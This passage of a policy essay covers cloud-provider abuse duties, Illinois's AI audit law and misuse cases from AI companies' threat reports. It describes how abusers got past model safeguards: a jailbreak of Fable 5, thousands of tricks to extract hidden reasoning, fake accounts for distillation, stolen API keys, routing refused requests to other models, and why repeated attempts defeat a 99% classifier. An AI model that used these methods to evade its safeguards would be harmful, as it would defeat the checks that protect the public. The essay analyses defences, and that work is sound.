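| Customer attacking other computers | Very little | Limit new accounts, act on complaints and share warning signs |
| Reseller's customer | Very little | Drop resellers that repeatedly ignore abuse |
| Front company renting thousands of chips | No | Check ownership and monitor large jobs |
| Small group quietly running a downloaded model | No | None of the above would work reliably |

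For most small customers, these duties could reasonably replace a universal identity check, which does little against determined abusers. They can't replace ownership checks on the largest customers, because sanctions and the remote-access rule depend on who the customer is. A banned company remains banned even if its account shows no sign of abuse.

The last row is the hardest because the group may never attack anyone from its server. It could use the model to write malicious code, download the code and launch the attack from somewhere else. The provider would see only a customer running a model, as thousands of honest customers do.

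### What Illinois will audit

Governments also need a way to check whether companies follow these standards. Illinois chose independent audits for AI developers. Its law, SB 315, passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit requirement for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and address catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. From January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year.

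The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain every failure and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send the report to state officials. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

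Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the law. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of only the section on frameworks, which might leave out duties such as reporting safety incidents.

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says that the fee can't depend on the result and that the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer. The auditor must also get access to the material it reasonably needs. But an auditor who wants the same contract next year still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, so a future version could let the state choose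 the auditors and bill the developers.

Passing an audit will show that a developer largely followed the law and its own framework. It won't prove the model is safe, because the developer decides in that framework which dangerous capabilities to look for and how to respond to them. A company with a weak framework could pass more easily than one that set a demanding standard and fell slightly short.

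### How an audit of a cloud provider would differ

SB 315 applies to a cloud provider only if it also develops large models, and even then the audit covers the provider's own models, not the customers who rent its chips. The audit could also miss some of the security risks to model weights. OpenAI, for example, keeps its models largely in data centres owned by other companies, so an auditor may have to rely on those companies' security certificates.

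An audit of a cloud provider would have to examine how the provider separates customers, which employees can reach customers' files, how it supervises resellers and how it handles complaints. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department request an audit of a provider's identity checks. A provider could have passed by showing that it had collected and verified every document, even if hackers were using its servers.

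Looking at a random sample of accounts wouldn't reveal much either, because abusers are so rare. If an auditor examines *n* random accounts and finds no abuse, the true rate of abuse could still be as high as about:

3 ÷ n

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen accounts and finds no abuse, the upper limit on the share of abusive accounts is 1% at 95% confidence. A provider with a million customers could therefore pass this test with 10,000 abusive accounts.

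An auditor would learn more by testing the provider's response. The auditor could open accounts under false names, imitate the start of an attack against a computer set up for the test, and send complaints to see how quickly staff act. Findley and colleagues tested banks in a similar way by posing as owners of shell companies. The auditor should also include harmless but unusual accounts to measure how often the provider suspends honest customers.

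### Small providers and box-ticking

Any of these standards would be harder for small companies to meet. NSTAC found that they often lack tools to detect fraud and stolen accounts, and that some have to build their own because such tools are not always on sale. Searching for abuse can also create legal risk, because a company that finds a problem may face claims from customers, and one that suspends an honest customer by mistake may have to pay damages. Small providers in particular may decide not to search for abuse in order to avoid these risks.

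The 2024 draft was meant to account for this with a programme suited to each provider's size. The Chamber's tiers would make duties more predictable, since a company could look them up instead of guessing what officials would accept. However, attackers could move to providers in the tier with the weakest rules. The best protection for a small host may be a short list of inexpensive measures, such as limits on new accounts, two-step login and a monitored address for complaints, together with free access to the consortium's tools.

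Rules of this kind can also turn into box-ticking. An auditor can easily confirm that the board or a senior manager approved a policy and that staff attended a training course. The draft asked for such approval and for any necessary training, but neither stops an attack. Kelly and Saade recommend that providers set targets for reducing abuse and keep measuring their progress.

If regulators reward providers for suspending many accounts, honest customers will lose theirs, and if they reward them for reporting little abuse, providers will stop looking for it. The time a provider takes to respond to a valid complaint is harder to manipulate, especially if auditors send some of the complaints. Regulators could publish this response time alongside the share of suspensions later reversed, so that a provider couldn't improve it by suspending everyone who attracts a complaint.

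## What can be done about misuse that needs little compute?

The best argument against compute-based controls is that many abusers, such as people who write fraudulent emails with a hosted model, use far too little compute to reach a threshold. The main public evidence of such misuse is AI companies' own reports on the abusers they catch.

### Which routes did abusers take?

In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. These characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). If each message took 6,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters, the messages used about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, or one 3,500th of the European threshold for extra safety duties. The studio bought access to Claude through resellers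 and didn't rent the chips itself.

A French-speaking activist paid for even less compute by using stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and charge it to a customer's account. In spring 2026 the activist spent a month using the keys to attack European political organisations, targeting 42 and getting inside at least 14. The activist also built a dark-web service where people could look up members of a political movement by name.

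Reports on earlier cases describe similar routes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) covers an apparent surveillance operation, probably Chinese, that used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another US company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a crime network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to use AI to make its scams more efficient. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) discusses a spying campaign from November 2025 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, carried out much of the hacking.

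The table asks whether a compute threshold or a check on the largest cloud customers would have noticed each case.

| Case | Route | Would a compute control have noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance operation, 2025 | Models from OpenAI and another US company | No |
| Cambodian scam network, 2025 | Hosted model | No |
| Spying campaign with Claude Code, 2025 | Hosted model | No |
| Russian spying on Ukraine and its allies, 2026 | Hosted model | No |
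| Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Hosted model and stolen keys | No, although one member used ten ordinary cloud servers |
| Attacks on political organisations, 2026 | Stolen keys | No |
| Fake people on dating apps, 2026 | Hosted model, through resellers | No |
| Bird flu research from an unsupported country, 2026 | Hosted model, through a rented US server | No |
| Alibaba's copying of Claude's reasoning, 2026 | Hosted model, through thousands of fake accounts | Not the copying, but perhaps the training that followed |

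The bird flu case poses a problem for critics of universal identity checks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the researcher's country, so the researcher connected through a small American server to hide their location. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required the server company to ask for identification, which might at least have given investigators a name.

Alibaba's case is the only one that involves training a large model. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and says Alibaba used them to train its Qwen models, a form of distillation. A compute provider could notice the training if Alibaba rented chips from it, but could not tell where the training data came from.

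### What the companies can't see

Every case in the table involves a hosted model, but this doesn't show that abusers avoid open-weight ones. A company sees only the requests that reach its own servers, so it can't see what someone does with a model downloaded to their own computer. That misuse might become public only after an attack, if investigators find the model.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel activity it found, not as typical misuse. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to analyse. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge better detection may explain part of the increase.

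Careless abusers are probably overrepresented too. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often less sophisticated, while skilled abusers make each request look innocent. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how readers see these events. Its report accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying its models and presents its newest safeguards as effective.

These reports show that people misuse AI in these ways and that some do serious damage, but we can't infer from them how common each one is.

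### Changing a downloaded model costs very little

The compute needed to fine-tune an open-weight model is so cheap that no price or threshold would deter an abuser. At the earlier price of $2 an hour per chip, the two fine-tuning examples from the start come to:

- 8 billion parameters and 10 million tokens: 20 minutes, or about 67 cents
- 100 billion active parameters and 1 billion tokens: 417 hours, or about $830

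These figures exclude failed attempts and the work of collecting examples, which can cost far more than the chips. One training pass through 300 million tokens of the missing biology text would cost about $17 for the filtered models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained. Gathering that text would be much harder for an attacker than paying for the training. Removing a model's refusals is easier than teaching it something new, because the knowledge is already in the model.

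How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. Epoch AI estimates that they trail closed models in hacking by about half a year. For some tasks, though, there is no gap. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest general model, to find several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, as could two other models that were less capable than Fable 5.

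Safeguards on hosted models may also affect how quickly open models catch up. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from leading American models before it released GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that later built attacks on Firefox. Zhipu gave up on Fable 5 because the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. If this account is right, strong safeguards can slow copying, but only if every leading company has them. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of GLM 5.3's skill came from copying.

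### Blocking requests instead of people

Companies that host models can refuse dangerous requests without knowing who sent them. They train the model itself to decline, and they add misuse classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. For Fable 5, the process works roughly like this:

1. A user sends a request.
2. A classifier estimates whether the request or the answer could help with a cyberattack.
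3. If it looks safe enough, Fable 5 answers.
4. If not, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, someone who finds a minor way around a classifier may gain help only with ordinary work, such as routine debugging. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected it to frustrate users.

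After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Even if it blocked only 0.5% of harmless requests, a programmer who sent 200 a day would have about one blocked each day. The disruption is mild, though, because a slightly weaker model still answers the request.

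A 99% block rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. These percentages assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, and Anthropic's figure covers only one known technique. But abusers do make many attempts to find what works. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its hidden reasoning. Nearly all of them failed, but the lab then used the few that worked in a much larger campaign.

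Anthropic's classifiers worked in two biology cases without requiring an identity document. They blocked a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. They also kept the bird flu researcher on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, for weeks. Anthropic estimates that these models mostly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis.

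But the classifiers let through a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A customer of a reseller wrote it with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. The application was about weakening a virus, which is a normal step towards a vaccine. Knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is equally useful for making one more dangerous, so no classifier can tell from the text alone which purpose the writer has.

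Users blocked from one model can also switch to another. The software platform behind the chikungunya application served dozens of researchers, and its developer programmed it to send biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that abusers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation.

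### Following an account over time

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic found a user buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers through a third country to get around European trade controls. The user asked for price quotes, supplier lists and help with tender documents, each of which looks ordinary on its own.

Anthropic monitors accounts for such patterns, examining details such as where an account connects from and whether someone seems to be reselling access. It also tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation. Its investigators never contact most users.

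Guru and colleagues' data suggest that a provider can concentrate on a few activities instead of treating everyone interested in security as a suspect. The number of hacking techniques an account asked about correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). A better sign was asking for help moving from one computer to another inside a network the attacker had already entered. Only 54 of the 832 accounts did this, and their average score was 56.4 out of 100, against 46.8 for the whole group. These scores are Anthropic's own judgements of risk, not measurements of damage.

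Banned users often regain access. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days. When Anthropic banned one set of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second set.

Misuse through stolen keys is even harder to detect, because the account belongs to a real customer with a good record. The French-speaking activist switched between keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Customers need to protect their keys, and providers need to notice when an account is suddenly used for something new.

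### More access for people who can show why they need it

A classifier strict enough to stop attackers will also stop the security workers who defend against them. Companies have responded with vetted access, in which the public gets a restricted model and professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security workers use Claude for tasks that both attackers and defenders perform. Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable hacking model in June 2026, was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and was available only to selected organisations.

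This limits identity checks to people who ask for a dangerous skill. A hospital's security team has a good reason to apply for access, but a student who wants help with an essay never has to. Anthropic wants a similar arrangement for advanced biology. Based on the cases its classifiers missed, it concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer such skills.

But vetting a biologist is harder than checking a passport. The scientists in Anthropic's cases were working researchers, and Anthropic does not assert that they meant harm. Some may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret bioweapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Checking a researcher's institution and its funders may therefore reveal more than checking the researcher's identity.

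But an applicant's institution is an imprecise guide too. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Refusing every applicant from these institutions would mainly block harmless work. A scheme that relies on well-known employers would also exclude independent security researchers and scientists at small universities, unless it gave them another way to qualify.

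Programmes that give vetted partners special access also attract attackers. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. It did not reach the model, but each partner is another company whose accounts an intruder can try to steal.

Vetting can also expand from covering a single skill to covering a whole model. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anyone who wanted the model for an ordinary purpose would have had to wait.

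### When OpenAI and Anthropic ask for ID

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that wanted API access to its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic introduced identity checks for some Claude users in April 2026 and added them to a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July. The table draws on the companies' help pages, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

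| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Access to certain products, features, models or programmes | Certain capabilities, "routine platform integrity checks", and other safety or compliance measures |
| Documents | Original government photo ID and sometimes a selfie, business records, or both | Original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie |
| Retention | No period given | Anthropic sets the limit but gives no period |
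| Failed check | User keeps existing access | Several attempts, then a help form |
| Appeal | Only if the notice offers one, and staff can't override a result | Online form for users who lose their account |

The consequences of failing verification differ more than the table shows. OpenAI requires it only for additional access, so a customer who fails keeps the access they had. Anthropic can require verification to keep an account when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail.

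Honest people can fail identity checks for trivial reasons. A developer on OpenAI's forum, ryanlldridge, sent a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical identity document. OpenAI rejected it, and the developer could not try again. Neither company accepts digital identity documents, which rules out privacy-preserving credentials.

For Anthropic's checks, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic's staff can view them when reviewing an appeal. TechCrunch asked when Persona would delete them and got no immediate answer (*Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID*, 2026). How long Persona keeps them matters because thieves have repeatedly stolen such documents from other companies.

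These checks would slow down some of the abusers in the threat reports. OpenAI lets a person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts. But Moonshot reached Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. At $18 each, the price strangers offered for borrowed documents in South Korea, that many identities would cost about $97,000, a small sum for a company that trains leading models. Requiring a live selfie would raise the price, because the person lending the document would have to take part.

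Criminals can also defeat identity verification itself. The Russian-speaking group that attacked AI companies sent victims to fake verification pages that passed their details on to the real service. Once the victims had proved who they were, the group took over the verified sessions. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) had already listed AI-powered services for creating synthetic identities among its misuse cases.

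### Did the restrictions on Fable 5 play a part?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News of Anthropic's identity checks spread in the same weeks, and many people connected the checks to the order. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that the company might want the checks so it could bring the models back.

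The dates make this very unlikely. Anthropic's help page already described the checks on 13 April and listed the same triggers then as on 21 June, as Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* shows. Anthropic published the new privacy policy on 8 June, according to the text ConductAtlas compared with the previous version. That was a day before Fable 5 came out and four days before the government's order.

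The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, a week before the privacy policy took effect. The announcement mentions no identity check, and Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar denied any link between Fable 5 and the checks. The checks would have been a poor way to enforce the order because most American driving licences don't show citizenship, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out.

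The order therefore did not lead to the checks, but it could still encourage broader ones. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality, so it cut off every user, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that AI companies now need to consider controls on their users' nationality. A company that expects another such order has a reason to collect proof of nationality from every user in advance, as cloud providers would have had under the 2024 proposal.

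### A check for the few, or the start of checks for everyone?

Read favorably, these checks are a good example of targeting. Shihipar said that Anthropic's change affected only a "small subset" of users, whose accounts it had flagged but not banned. Without the check, some of them might have lost their accounts with no chance to prove themselves. Anthropic's summary of the policy, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, limits the change to consumer accounts. OpenAI's customers can keep using what they already have.

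*什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, argues that anonymous use of AI is ending. By its account, OpenAI started identity checks with developers in April 2025 and began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026. Anthropic announced a policy change that June, and a week later a ChatGPT user posted a screenshot of a request for an identity document and a live video.

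The sequence is real, but it mixes different kinds of events. An age check protects children and has little to do with misuse, and one screenshot can't show that OpenAI had begun verifying ordinary users. The more serious worry is that the companies' written rules do little to limit whom they can check. Shihipar described a narrow appeals process, but Anthropic's help page also mentions "certain capabilities" and routine checks, so Anthropic could verify many more users without changing its rules.

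Numbers would distinguish the two readings better than policies can. Anthropic would not tell TechCrunch how many users the "small subset" contained. If it were 0.5% of 30 million users, it would be 150,000 people. Companies could publish:

- the share of active users they asked for identification each month, and the reason
- the share of long-standing users they had ever asked
- how many passed, failed or left without trying
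- how many bans they reversed on appeal
- which models and features required a check

The second figure matters because small monthly shares add up. If a company checked a random 1% of its users every month, it would have checked about 45% of those who stayed for five years. Checking only flagged accounts might mean checking the same people repeatedly, so the total share of users checked would stay low.

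The checks would look targeted if the share of users checked stayed small and rose only when the company found more abuse. They would look like a step towards checking everyone if that share kept growing when the company had not found more abuse, if new users had to verify at sign-up, or if the standard model came to require the check. Removing a check when it is no longer useful would also suggest that it was targeted. Once people can download a model with the same dangerous skill, a document check on the hosted version protects much less, so a company targeting the risk would have good reason to drop it.

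The evidence currently fits the reassuring interpretation slightly better, because both companies still give most people access without requiring a document. But this evidence is weak because it comes mainly from the companies' own descriptions.

### Is it worse to have a company read your messages or your passport?

Classifiers and account monitoring let most people avoid an identity check, but they examine what everyone writes. Some of that is more private than anything in a passport, since a person may tell a chatbot about an illness, an affair or a crime they have witnessed.

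The company has to process the user's words anyway to answer, so an automated check that runs at the same moment and keeps nothing adds little exposure. Storage, human review and disclosure expose users more. Under Anthropic's policy, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic separates flagged text from the user's account when it trains safety systems, but it can reconnect them to enforce its rules.

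An identity check affects fewer people but creates a record the company did not need before. Anthropic's policy covers an image of the identity document, its number, the user's date of birth and a template of their face. The check also links a verified name to an account that was held under a nickname, and to any conversations the company has kept from it.

Anthropic says governments may request the content of conversations as well as account records. Its July policy also lets it share personal data without a legal demand if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or address illegal activity. Such disclosures reveal far more when the user's name has been verified.

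For most users, automated monitoring with quick deletion of data is probably less intrusive than verification, and it is much better at finding misuse. But quick deletion can also make misuse harder to detect. The chikungunya platform routed its users' requests through a service that kept no data, which hid what the users were doing. Anthropic argues that providers must retain some data to recognise misuse in biology.

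Companies could let customers who want to use an AI's riskiest skills choose which kind of privacy to give up. Customers who stayed anonymous would let the company store and review those conversations for a fixed period. A laboratory with confidential research could instead verify who is responsible for its conversations and have them deleted sooner. People who never ask for these skills would need neither arrangement.
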